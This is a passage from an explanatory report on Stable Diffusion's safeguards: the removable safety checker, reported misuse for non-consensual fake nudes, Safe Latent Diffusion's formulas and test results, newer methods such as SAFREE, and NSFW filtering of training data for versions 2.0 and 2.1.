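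Users also removed the checker to save memory. By InvokeAI's figures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 used 3.4 gigabytes of a graphics card's memory at reduced numerical precision, and the checker used another 1.2 gigabytes. The checker would not run on cards with less than 6 gigabytes, so owners of 4-gigabyte cards could run the model only without it. On larger cards, it reduced the maximum image size. The checker also added about a second per image, which InvokeAI thought most users would not notice.

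Other people objected to having a filter on their own computer. The visitor who wanted the swimsuit picture compared the demo to a monastery. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, took a similar view shortly before the release. In an interview that Baio quotes, he called OpenAI's efforts to limit what its users could make "paternalistic" and said that the benefits of image generators would far outweigh the harm. His company was therefore unlikely to build a filter that users could not remove.

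Many people simply wanted sexual pictures. Within two days of the release, Reddit had at least three forums devoted to them. In the autumn, a community called Unstable Diffusion gathered on the chat service Discord for the same purpose. Gupta (2022), in *Unstable Diffusion*, studied related discussions on Reddit, where users traded advice on improving such pictures, getting round safety controls, and saving their work in case the Discord server was banned.

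It is hard to tell how large each of these groups was, because someone who wants nude pictures may also have a valid complaint about fractals. The checker also did not distinguish nudes of invented adults from nudes of real people who never agreed to them, a distinction most people would want. The two can look equally explicit, and none of the seventeen phrases concerned identity or consent. Users who removed the checker to make the first kind of picture could therefore also make the second.

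### The first reports of misuse

The earliest documented case followed the leak of the model before its public release. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that 4chan users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. It dates the incident to 17 August 2022, two days before the checker was added to the sampling script, so these users had no checker to disable.

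On 24 August, two days after the public release, Reddit banned the three forums. Baio's post includes a screenshot of one ban notice, which cited Reddit's rule against non-consensual intimate media. He presumed that the cause was a rapid influx of fake nudes of famous actresses and singers. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation*, an entry in another incident monitor, classified the episode as an incident and not merely a hazard, since people had already shared the images and Reddit had acted. (The monitor's summaries are themselves AI-generated.)

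These reports show that people used Stable Diffusion for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but not how many of the pictures depended on removing the checker. NCII means sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. Some users may have switched the checker off, while others may have had an early copy of the software without it or posted explicit pictures that it missed.

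Ordinary people with even a single photograph online were also at risk. The Decoder's *Undressed by a prompt* (2022) describes a test by Denis Shiryaev, who runs an AI company and wanted to warn the public. He found it easy to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude with Stable Diffusion. He considered the software much easier to use than DeepNude, a program that had done the same in 2019 until its makers withdrew it after heavy criticism. The Decoder noted that Stability AI prohibited sexual material on DreamStudio, where the company could enforce the rule. Nobody could check whether people with their own copy of the model obeyed the licence.

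### A failed safeguard or a working default

Some people took the removals as proof that a safeguard had failed. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, makes this case about the model's protections in general. Its review *Stable Diffusion* argues that the open release "allows for easy removal of those protections", and that people have used the model to make lifelike images of child sexual abuse, sometimes thousands at a time. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), a paper on retraining image models, cites Stable Diffusion's filter as a guardrail that malicious users could easily remove.

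The developers' choices give this reading some support. The CompVis model card made the checker part of the model's intended use. The developers also hid the phrases to prevent reverse-engineering, which would be an odd precaution if every user welcomed the filter. The checker treated pictures that resembled children more strictly, which is hard to explain as a matter of the viewer's taste. In November, after reports of celebrity nudes, Stability AI released an update meant to stop Stable Diffusion from making explicit images (Fortune, 2023).

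On the other reading, the checker was a default for people who did not want to see sexual images, and it did that job. The release statement described it that way. Accidental exposure was a real problem, since Schramowski and colleagues had got nudity from prompts that did not ask for it. A user who wants to avoid such images has no reason to remove the filter. Rando and colleagues showed that it would still miss some explicit pictures, but a filter that catches most of them is useful to someone who wants to see none.

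App builders had a similar interest. *So you want to add AI image generation to your website?*, a developer's guide, says the checker essentially solved the problem of showing NSFW pictures to users who did not expect them. Those users saw an error message or a black square instead. The hosting company Replicate took a similar approach with later image models. Its *Safety checking* explains that a checker "intended to protect users" stays on for people who generate pictures through its website, while developers who connect their own programs may turn it off because of false alarms. The warning that accompanied the Diffusers option made almost the same distinction, between private experiments and anything the public would see.

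The second reading fits the design better. A developer who wanted to stop determined users would not have made the only barrier a separate step in a program those users could edit, or added an official way to skip it two months later. But the default protected people only if the author of their software had kept it. AUTOMATIC's web UI left it off for everyone, including people who would have wanted it and who, like the users in August, had not chosen to see such pictures. There also seems to be no count of how many unwanted pictures the checker blocked, or of how many people ran the model with it.

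The second reading, like the release statement, leaves out the people in the pictures. A filter that the maker of a fake nude can switch off does nothing for the person shown, however well it serves users who keep it. In November 2022, Gupta wrote that such people might have to deny one invented picture after another, some set in places they had really visited, and that they had no practical way to stop the maker or remove pictures already in circulation. He had argued earlier that developers should plan for the worst case, with controls that could still limit the harm after a powerful model was released, but Stable Diffusion 1 had no such control for NCII.

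Stability AI later used different safeguards depending on who ran the software. Its *Stable Safety* describes filtering prompts and finished pictures in the company's own hosted applications, and removing unsafe images from the training data for the models that people download.

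## Safety guidance during image generation and its off switch

The safety checker can only withhold a finished picture. In November 2022, Schramowski and colleagues published Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a method that changes the picture while the U-Net is still generating it. With SLD, a prompt that would have produced a nude might produce a clothed figure instead of a black square. SLD does this by adding a term, called safety guidance, to the formula for classifier-free guidance.

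SLD needs no extra classifier and no retraining. A model trained on unfiltered web images can generate nudity and violence, so it can also predict what they would look like at any stage of generating an image. SLD uses those predictions to steer the image away from such content.

### A third noise prediction

Classifier-free guidance already uses a conditional and an unconditional noise prediction. SLD adds a third, conditioned on a written description of unsafe content. The team's description lists twenty items, including hate, violence, suicide, nudity, blood, drug use, weapons and cruelty, and was inspired by the content policies of services such as DALL-E. It covers violence, which the safety checker ignores, and is written in plain English, whereas the checker's developers published their phrases only as embeddings.

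The program subtracts a term, γ, inside the guidance formula:

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional − γ)

γ = μ × (unsafe − unconditional)

Here "unsafe" is the prediction for the list, and μ is a factor from 0 to 1 that the program calculates separately for each of the latent's 16,384 numbers. Where μ is 0, γ is also 0 and guidance works as usual, while a μ of 1 makes the program subtract the whole shift towards the unsafe content.

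Suppose that for one of those numbers the unconditional prediction is 0.10, the prediction with the prompt is 0.14 and the unsafe prediction is 0.15. With a guidance scale of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. If μ is 1, then γ is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.05) = 0.025. This is below the unconditional 0.10 because the unsafe list raises the prediction slightly more than the prompt does, so subtracting γ more than cancels the prompt's effect.

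### Threshold, scale, warm-up and momentum

To choose μ, the program subtracts the unsafe prediction from the prompt's prediction and compares the difference with a threshold, λ. If the difference is at or above λ, μ is 0. Otherwise, μ is the size of the difference multiplied by a safety scale, s_S, and capped at 1. In the example, the difference is 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.01, which is below a threshold of 0. With a safety scale of 1,000, the product is 10, so μ is capped at 1.

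The paper's equation for this step has a misprint. It gives the factor as max(1, |φ|), where φ is the difference multiplied by the scale, which would make 1 the lowest possible value instead of the highest. The text describes clipping the factor to avoid visible flaws in the picture. In the example, an uncapped factor of 10 would make γ 0.5 and the guided prediction −3.35. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a version of the released pipeline for another machine-learning framework, also caps the factor at 1. Its code sets the cap with an argument named "max", which may be how the word got into the equation.

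The comparison with the threshold λ depends on the sign of the difference, so it treats some equivalent cases differently. If all three predictions in the example were negative (−0.10, −0.14 and −0.15), the prompt would pull just as strongly towards the unsafe content, but the difference would be +0.01, and with a threshold of 0 the program would apply no safety correction. A higher threshold catches such cases, along with others that have little to do with unsafe content. Schramowski and colleagues considered the threshold the most important of SLD's settings.

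Two more settings control the timing. One is the warm-up, the first few of the fifty or so rounds, when the program does not apply γ. The overall layout forms during these rounds, so later corrections mostly change details and the result stays close to the picture the user would have got without them.

Momentum strengthens a correction that keeps pointing the same way. The program keeps a running average, ν, of past values of γ, and adds a fraction of it to the current one:

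γ_t = μ × (unsafe − unconditional) + s_m × ν_t

ν_{t+1} = β_m × ν_t + (1 − β_m) × γ_t

The average starts at 0 and builds up even during the warm-up, so a picture that begins badly gets a stronger correction as soon as guidance starts. If a number got the same push in every round, momentum would eventually multiply that push by 1 ÷ (1 − s_m), which is about 1.4 when s_m is 0.3 and 2 when it is 0.5.

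The team combined these settings into four levels:

| Level | Warm-up rounds | Safety scale s_S | Threshold λ | Momentum scale s_m | β_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Users can choose among four levels of safety guidance because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different things. The weak level usually removes superficial blood splatters and may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic pictures, but it may leave a nude in the style of an oil painting unchanged. The medium level tends to add a bikini to a nude, and the two higher levels tend to add something more like a dress.

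The max level's warm-up, scale and threshold values fall outside the ranges the paper recommends. The team presented it as an option for sensitive uses, such as products for children, and advised also running the safety checker in those cases.

### Tests on real users' prompts

To test SLD, the team needed prompts that often led to unsafe pictures. They took them from Lexica, which at the time stored prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion, along with the resulting pictures. They searched it for 26 words and phrases, such as "bullying" and "vandalism", in seven categories, and kept the prompts behind up to 250 pictures for each word or phrase. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, which they published as I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts".

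An automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, and its scores correlated only weakly with how often a prompt produced an inappropriate image. A filter that searched prompts for bad words would therefore have missed most of the prompts that led to such images.

The team generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at each level, or about 47,000 pictures per level. Two classifiers judged them. Q16 looks for a wide range of offensive content and learned from photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to praiseworthy. NudeNet looks for nudity, and the team counted only exposed genitals. A picture counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. The percentages were:

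| Category | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 24 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 16 | 27 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Sexual | 35 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Shocking | 52 | 28 | 41 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 14 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
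| All | 39 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

Some of these flags are false alarms, because Q16 is strict. The team estimated the classifiers' false alarm rate at roughly the 9% flagged at max, so most of the pictures still flagged at that setting may be harmless. The same errors inflate the other columns. If the classifiers wrongly flag 9% of harmless pictures and miss no harmful ones, the true shares would be about 33% without a safeguard, 22% at weak, 11% at medium, 4% at strong and zero at max. This rough correction suggests that SLD works somewhat better than the raw figures indicate.

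Individual batches can be much worse than the averages. The team estimated the share of inappropriate images in the worst batch of ten that someone would get after trying 25 prompts. It was 96% without a safeguard, 72% at the strong level and 60% at max, though false alarms affect a worst case even more than an average.

They also repeated their test with the prompts that paired a nationality or country with the word "body". At the strong level, the average share of nude pictures fell from 35% to 9.25%, and Japan's fell from over 75% to 12%. Prompts for the countries with the most nudity before still tended to produce more of it (correlation 0.52), so SLD reduced the bias learned from the training data but did not remove it.

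### Negative prompts as a safeguard

Users already had a simpler way to keep things out of a picture. A negative prompt is text naming what the image should not contain, and the program puts its prediction where the guidance formula normally has the unconditional one:

guided prediction = negative + s × (conditional − negative)

When Schramowski and colleagues used their list of unsafe content as a negative prompt, the classifiers flagged 18% of the pictures, slightly fewer than with SLD at the medium level. Medium SLD did better only on violence and tied on self-harm and illegal activity. The paper states that negative prompting is less effective than SLD, but its figures support this only for the strong and max levels.

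The team noticed that the max level often changes pictures about as much as a negative prompt does, and the formulas show why. With a threshold of 1 and a scale of 5,000, μ is 1 for almost every number in the latent. Leaving momentum aside, SLD then becomes

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unsafe)

which differs from the negative-prompt formula only in its first term. With the numbers from the earlier example, SLD gives 0.025 and the negative prompt gives 0.15 + 7.5 × (0.14 − 0.15) = 0.075.

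The better argument for SLD is that it is more selective than a negative prompt. A negative prompt acts on the whole latent from the first denoising step, so it changes harmless images too, while SLD's lower levels leave much of the image unchanged. SLD's pipeline also leaves the negative prompt free for users' own purposes.

### The effect on image quality

The abstract of the SLD paper claims "no adverse effect on overall image quality", but the evidence is mixed. FID, where lower is better, rose from 14.43 without SLD to 15.81, 16.90, 18.28 and 18.76 at SLD's four levels. A measure of how well the pictures matched their prompts hardly changed.

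The team gave more weight to human opinion. They generated pairs of pictures, one with SLD and one without, and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick the better one or say they had no preference. In 62% to 64% of answers, people rated the guided picture at least as good as the original. Since this total includes answers of no preference, it would be above half even if the two versions were equally good. A more informative breakdown in the appendix shows that as guidance got stronger, people moved from having no preference to preferring the guided pictures. The team thought this might be because the guided pictures showed more cheerful things, such as happy pets.

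Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) later reported less favourable results in *SAFREE*, which introduced a rival method. They generated pictures from everyday captions and scored how well the two matched. The score was 31.3 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, 31.0 with SLD at medium, 29.6 at strong and 28.5 at max. At the two higher levels, pictures followed even harmless prompts less closely.

The same team also found SLD less effective. They looked only for nudity, which the max level reduced from 17.8% to 11.5% on I2P prompts, a cut of about a third. In the original test, the share of flagged pictures in the sexual category had fallen by more than four-fifths. The tests used different counting methods, which may explain much of the gap, but the figures make it hard to accept that the max level brings unsafe content close to zero.

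### Why it was easy to leave out

Safety guidance was always in a separate pipeline from the ordinary Stable Diffusion one, so people who wanted it had to choose that pipeline. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* already described it in version 0.8.0 of the library. Most users who generated pictures without safety guidance therefore hadn't removed anything, just as people who installed AUTOMATIC's web UI had no safety checker to disable.

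Those who did choose it could adjust everything. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation page for the pipeline, explains how to read and edit the list of unsafe content and how to pick one of the four levels. Its entry for the safety scale also states when guidance will be disabled. In the version from MindSpore Lab, the program checks this setting before it starts. If guidance is off, the U-Net makes two predictions per round instead of three, and the rest of the process runs as usual. (The program then displays the warning "Safety checker disabled!", which names the wrong safeguard.)

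Switching SLD off also saves time. Yoon and colleagues measured 9.82 seconds per picture with SLD, against 6.78 seconds for two methods that change the weights beforehand and then generate pictures normally. The extra 45% is about what a third prediction would be expected to add.

The team deliberately made the method adjustable, citing Stable Diffusion's policy of giving users as much transparency and control as possible. Like the original pipeline, theirs ran a safety checker at the end and blacked out flagged pictures, but it also returned the unaltered pictures separately so users could look at them if they wished. This suits a safeguard that, like the original checker, is meant for the user.

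Because SLD leaves the model's weights unchanged, no code-only version of it could have been much harder to remove. The documentation mentions that the pipeline also works with the ordinary Stable Diffusion weights. Conversely, if safety guidance is turned off, the same weights produce a nude where they had produced a clothed figure.

SLD depends on the model's ability to make explicit images. If the model had never learned what nudity looks like, the third prediction would contain nothing useful to subtract. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advised against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data, although they wanted developers to curate it more carefully. (They also found that SLD improved Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI had trained on filtered pictures.) Their advice suits a developer who controls the pipeline and wants to decide case by case what to suppress.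 If anyone can download the weights, following it leaves every copy able to make explicit images and relies on each user to suppress them.

### The warning about censorship

The list of unsafe content is ordinary text, so whoever runs the pipeline can put anything in it. SLD's developers recognised that others could use similar techniques to censor image generators, and they urged everyone who deploys SLD to state openly what it suppresses. They also warned that someone could reverse the guidance to make a model produce mainly inappropriate images.

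The worry about censorship applies mostly to hosted services, where users cannot inspect the pipeline. Rando and colleagues had made a similar point about the safety checker's hidden phrases, but safety guidance is harder to notice. The checker's black square shows users that a filter has acted, whereas someone who asks for a picture of a protest and gets a quiet street may think the model is bad at protests. The released pipeline partly addresses this by returning the list it applied with each picture, but a company running a service can choose not to pass the list on.

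The team also acknowledged limits to the idea that a model has a general sense of what is inappropriate. The model's associations come from the people and cultures represented in the web pictures it was trained on, and people disagree about what is inappropriate.

### From optional to unmaintained

The 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* describes the pipeline as deprecated. People can still use it, but Hugging Face no longer tests it or accepts changes to it, and advises anyone who has problems to go back to the last version of Diffusers that supported it.

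This probably happened in 2025. The change list for *Diffusers 0.34.0*, from mid-2025, includes work to make the "safe diffusion" tests pass on newer hardware. The list for the next version, *Diffusers 0.35.0*, includes a documentation change titled "Deprecated pipelines" but does not include the names of those pipelines.

The library as a whole is still very active. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists three releases in October 2026, with support for new image and video models and for protein design. Deprecation does not delete existing copies, and a programmer could add safety guidance to another pipeline in a few lines of code. But an unmaintained option protects fewer people each year as users move to newer models and software.

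### Newer methods that leave the weights alone

Researchers are still developing safeguards that need no retraining, and they now try to improve on SLD. SAFREE, by Yoon and colleagues, mainly corrects the prompt rather than the noise predictions. It turns a list of unsafe phrases into embeddings, which together define a region of the embedding space. It then leaves out each token of the user's prompt in turn and measures how far the average embedding of the remaining tokens is from that region. If removing a token moves the average noticeably further away, that token was pulling the prompt towards unsafe content.

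SAFREE removes the part of such a token's embedding that points in an unsafe direction and keeps the rest. In two dimensions, for example, if the unsafe direction is (1, 0), a token at (3, 4) moves to (0, 4). A further step keeps the result close to the original prompt so that it stays coherent. SAFREE applies the edited prompt for more rounds when the edit is large, and it also weakens some of the broad features that the edited prompt brings out in the latent.

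This approach suits prompts that researchers have optimised by computer to get past safeguards. Such a prompt may look like nonsense to a person, but the text encoder still gives it an embedding, which SAFREE can compare with the unsafe region. Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on four collections of these adversarial prompts as well as on I2P. The figures are the percentages that led to nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

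| Prompts | No safeguard | SLD medium | SLD max | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 14.2 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| P4D | 98.7 | 93.4 | 74.2 | 38.4 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 11.4 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7 | 94.2 | 83.7 | 58.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7 | 64.8 | 47.9 | 28.2 |

SLD at the medium level had little effect on the adversarial prompts in P4D and MMA-Diffusion. SAFREE did much better on every collection, and its pictures matched harmless captions almost as well as the unprotected model's (31.1 against 31.3). It took about as long per picture as SLD. More than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still got through SAFREE.

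SAFREE also works with newer models. On the P4D prompts, it reduced nudity from 70.9% to 28.5% with Stable Diffusion XL, and from 71.5% to 27.1% with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different kind of network instead of the U-Net. Yoon and colleagues wanted people to be able to define "unsafe" for themselves. A user with post-traumatic stress disorder who finds pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing, to use their example, has good reason to leave the safeguard on.

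Other work tries to alter harmless pictures less. *Safe Sampling for Score-based Models* (Carvajal Reyes, 2024) estimates during generation what the finished picture will look like, rates how harmful it is likely to be, and corrects the process accordingly, with a further step to preserve the quality of low-risk pictures. *Detect and Guide* (2025) locates the unsafe region and applies SLD's guidance mainly there, so that the background stays as it was. It learns to find the region from about three labelled example pictures for each concept.

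All of these methods are more precise than SLD, but each adds steps to the sampling code. Yoon and colleagues present SAFREE as a "plug-and-play" addition that works with many models because it does not modify them. For the same reason, a user who runs one of those models at home can leave SAFREE out. Some researchers responded by training this kind of guidance into the weights.

Changes in the models can also make safety guidance unusable, even if no one intends to remove it. SLD works only with classifier-free guidance, because γ is a term in that formula. According to Releasebot, Diffusers added a fast image-editing version of Bria's Fibo 2.0 in October 2026 that runs in four rounds without classifier-free guidance. SLD cannot be applied to such a model, and even the strong level's seven-round warm-up would be longer than the whole process.

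## Removing explicit images from the training data

Safety guidance uses the sampling code to steer away from explicit images, but the weights can still produce them. A developer can instead keep such images out of the training data so that the U-Net never learns to generate them well, which nobody can undo by editing a line of code. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, a month after a public dispute over version 1.5 showed how little control the company had over the older models.

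### The dispute over version 1.5

In October 2022 Runway, Patrick Esser's employer, uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling the upload a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, made the request public in a thread titled *Legal issue(s)*. Hugging Face marked the files as disputed but left them online while it waited for a formal legal request. It did not know what the two companies had agreed and asked both to explain publicly.

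Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He wrote that Esser and Robin Rombach had developed the model, that the research and code had been open since the previous year, and that the model came with an open licence. He thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation", which implied that the company was a sponsor and not, as it considered itself, the owner. Another participant argued that version 1.5 continued the training of version 1.2, whose licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute anything derived from it. That seems right about the licence, though a private contract between the companies could still have forbidden the release.

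Stability AI soon withdrew the request, and Hugging Face removed the warning.

The takedown request was about ownership, but Stability AI said it had held back version 1.5 for safety reasons. Daniel Jeffries, its chief information officer, wrote that regulators and the public had asked the company to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses, so it had slowed down. People in the thread were mostly unimpressed. One pointed out that version 1.4 was already out and that users had learned to turn off its filter "in no time", so restricting its successor would only lead fewer people to upgrade. Another worried that the company would start filtering the training images, which would make the model worse at generating other images as well as nudes.

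Stability AI now promises filtered training data only for versions of Stable Diffusion that it developed exclusively. That wording leaves out version 1.5.

### The cutoffs in versions 2.0 and 2.1

LAION-5B is a list of image links and captions, and each entry includes a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the image is to be NSFW. Developers can filter the data by skipping every image that scores above a chosen cutoff. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced that the company had removed adult content this way. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the cutoff as 0.1, and describes that value as conservative and the filtering as a partial remedy.

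Two weeks later came version 2.1, for which the developers continued training with a cutoff of 0.98. A beach photograph with a score of 0.3, for example, would have been missing from the data for version 2.0 but available for the last part of training in version 2.1. The card gives the number of training steps at each stage, which add up as follows:

| Model | Steps with cutoff 0.1 | Steps with cutoff 0.98 |
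|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 512-pixel base | 1,400,000 | 0 |
| 2.1, 512-pixel base | 1,400,000 | 220,000 |
| 2.0, 768-pixel | 1,690,000 | 0 |
| 2.1, 768-pixel | 1,745,000 | 155,000 |

The looser cutoff therefore applied to about 14% of the training steps for the smaller version 2.1 model and 8% for the larger one.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the company made the change because the strict filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. The company wrote that the new setting still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes.

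Wrongly rejecting a photograph from the training data does more harm than a false alarm from the safety checker, because it affects every user of the finished model. Leu and colleagues found that the LAION classifier they tested flagged far more of the women than of the men in one collection of web photographs. If Stability AI used the same classifier or a similar one, a cutoff of 0.1 probably removed a great many photographs of clothed women.

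Under the looser cutoff, version 2.1 could train on a picture with a score of 0.9, which, taken at face value, means the picture is very probably explicit. How much adult content returned depends on how accurate the scores are, and Stability AI did not publish a count.

### No checker by default

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 without a working safety checker, and the history of its official *stable-diffusion-2* files includes a change labelled "disable safety checker".

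Some users were unsure what safeguards they had. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the forum of the fast.ai deep-learning course, the owner of a Twitter bot that posted generated pictures wanted to add the checker but could find no instructions. Someone else had assumed that the new model could not make explicit pictures unless a user retrained it. Adding the old checker by hand did not always work. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, one person followed the instructions with a retrained model, but the checker returned no result for plainly explicit pictures. The cause was an outdated copy of Diffusers, which ran without reporting a problem.

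Microsoft offers the models to business customers. Its catalogue page for the version that repaints part of a picture, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-inpainting*, warns that the model does not check its output for NSFW content. The page recommends Microsoft's own moderation service.

Filtering the training data made explicit images rarer but did not eliminate them, so users who wanted to see none would have been better off with both the filtering and the safety checker. Leaving out the checker makes some sense if the company trusted the filtering to do the same job.

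### Children and sexual content in one model

Emad Mostaque's argument for the filter was about child abuse. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he wrote on Discord, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model."

The argument for removing explicit images is that Stable Diffusion can combine concepts it learned separately. It can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one because it has learned what astronauts and horses look like. A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual pictures look like can combine those too, even if its training data never showed them together. Stability AI could not refuse prompts on other people's computers, so it had to remove either images of children or sexual images from the training data.

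A reader's comment below The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* said that Midjourney, a hosted service, could train on NSFW pictures because it could screen prompts, while an open model had to filter its training data and accept worse pictures as a result.

The other option was to remove images of children. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) treats the choice of what to remove as a search for the smallest set of concepts to delete. Deleting every picture of a person would be enough to prevent direct misuse, but the resulting model would be far less general than any existing commercial or open model. Deleting only pictures of children is narrower, but it requires a clear definition of "child" so that people can check whether the filter has worked. The paper, which appeared three years after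 Mostaque posed the choice, notes that nobody had yet evaluated that kind of filter.

Many users called the filter censorship. The people running Unstable Diffusion, the Discord community for sexual pictures, planned to raise money for models without restrictions. One of its moderators argued that nothing stops an artist's brush from drawing what the artist wants. Others defended artistic nudes, and a participant in the thread about version 1.5 thought the effort should go into detecting and prosecuting illegal uses.

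Mostaque replied that users could train NSFW content back in, and that none of his critics had explained why anyone should publish a model containing both kinds of picture. Comparing the model to a brush doesn't address this, because a brush can't make a photorealistic picture in a few seconds for someone who cannot paint. Defenders of artistic nudes have a better case, because the classifier scored pictures for nudity regardless of their purpose, and removing paintings of nudes deprived the model of something valuable. That loss still seems small compared with the harm Mostaque had in mind.

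### Effects of the filter and of the new text encoder

Users also complained that version 2.0 was worse. The Algorithmic Bridge found Reddit comments calling it "a step back" and "a regression", along with harsher ones. Some of the anger was about sexual pictures, but much of it was because adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist, to a prompt no longer had the usual effect. Users had been adding his name to get dramatic scenes with dragons.

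When Stability AI filtered the training images, it also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data. OpenAI had never published the data used to train its own encoder. According to Mostaque, that data was full of celebrities and artists and LAION's was not, so the new encoder had much less to associate with their names. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, likewise attributes the loss of sexual content to the filter and the loss of artists and celebrities to the encoder.

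The Algorithmic Bridge instead said that Stability AI had removed celebrity pictures and deleted artists' names from the captions. Mostaque denied removing artists deliberately, and the encoder is enough to explain the change. If the encoder's numbers barely distinguish "Greg Rutkowski" from any other name, the U-Net cannot produce his style, however many of his paintings were in the data. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, also blamed the encoder for the failure of the old tricks, and noted that negative prompts worked very well in the new version.

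Version 2.1 kept the new encoder but loosened the filter, so it can be used to separate their effects roughly. Stability AI reported better anatomy, hands and pictures of people, which suggests that the filter had contributed to those problems. The company also wrote that many of the old prompts worked again, so the encoder cannot have caused every prompt failure. However, version 2.1 also had more training, which could have helped by itself.

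Several participants in the thread about version 1.5 had argued that a model needs to see naked bodies to draw clothed ones, as art students do. Stability AI said the people looked wrong because the filter had removed too many images of people of every kind. Version 2.1 is consistent with both explanations, since the looser cutoff brought back clothed people along with some nudes.

Stable Diffusion 3 produced mangled hands and upside-down bodies, and users again blamed the removal of adult images. The technology news site 404 Media could not confirm this explanation, and Stability AI did not answer its questions.

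### Curating the data or steering the model

The month before version 2.0 came out, Rando and colleagues had recommended removing sensitive pictures from the training data, which they argued was "likely much more effective at preventing unsafe uses than any output filter". They also argued that safety is easier to build in at the design stage than to add afterwards. Schramowski and colleagues disagreed in part, because they expected a model trained without unsafe content to be harder to steer away from it. They called this a reasonable assumption but had not tested it directly.

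Their appendix has figures that bear on it, because they repeated their tests on version 2.0. The numbers are percentages of pictures that the classifiers flagged:

| Prompts | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 with SLD | 2.0 with SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual category | 35 | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| I2P, all categories | 39 | 40 | 9 | 10 |
| Country or nationality + "body" | 36 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

The I2P rows use SLD's max level. With the data filter, the share in the first row fell by only six points, but that row includes pictures that Q16 flagged for reasons other than nudity. The "body" prompts isolate nudity better because the team used only the nudity detector on them, and there the share fell by two-thirds. These prompts measure how often the model produces nudity when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so they are less useful for judging what a determined user could get.

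The filter made no difference over all categories combined, because Stability AI had filtered only for sexual content. Violent pictures went from 43% to 44%, pictures flagged as hate from 40% to 44%, and pictures flagged as harassment from 34% to 40%. Safety guidance reduced all of them.

Schramowski and colleagues concluded that combining filtering with SLD worked best. That is true for the sexual and "body" prompts, but across all categories SLD did slightly better on the unfiltered model. The difference, 9% against 10%, is too small to mean much.

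The results for the sexual category give little support to the worry that filtered models would be hard to steer. SLD's four levels cut the flagged share by 34%, 60%, 74% and 83% in version 1.4, and by 38%, 59%, 72% and 83% in version 2.0. With the "body" prompts, SLD removed three-quarters of the nudity from version 1.4 but only half from version 2.0. This fits the worry, though version 2.0 had much less nudity to remove.

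This only partly tests their view, because version 2.0 still had some concept of nudity. The filter had missed some explicit images. The team also pointed out that the text encoder's training data had not been filtered in the same way, so the encoder could still pass the meaning of "nudity" to the U-Net. A model with no concept of nudity might be impossible to steer away from it, but such a model would hardly need steering. The objection matters most for incompletely filtered models such as version 2.0, and SLD worked about as well on that version as on version 1.4.

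With the safeguards running, steering worked better than filtering: version 1.4 with SLD produced fewer flagged pictures than version 2.0 alone on every row. This supports Schramowski and colleagues' position where a company controls the pipeline. For a model that people download, the first two columns matter more, because anyone can switch SLD off. Version 1.4 then returns to 36% nudity on the "body" prompts, while version 2.0 stays at 12%. Rando and colleagues' argument is stronger in that case, at least for content that the developer has filtered. Some of the difference may come from the new encoder, as the team considered version 2.0 "essentially a different model".

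### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

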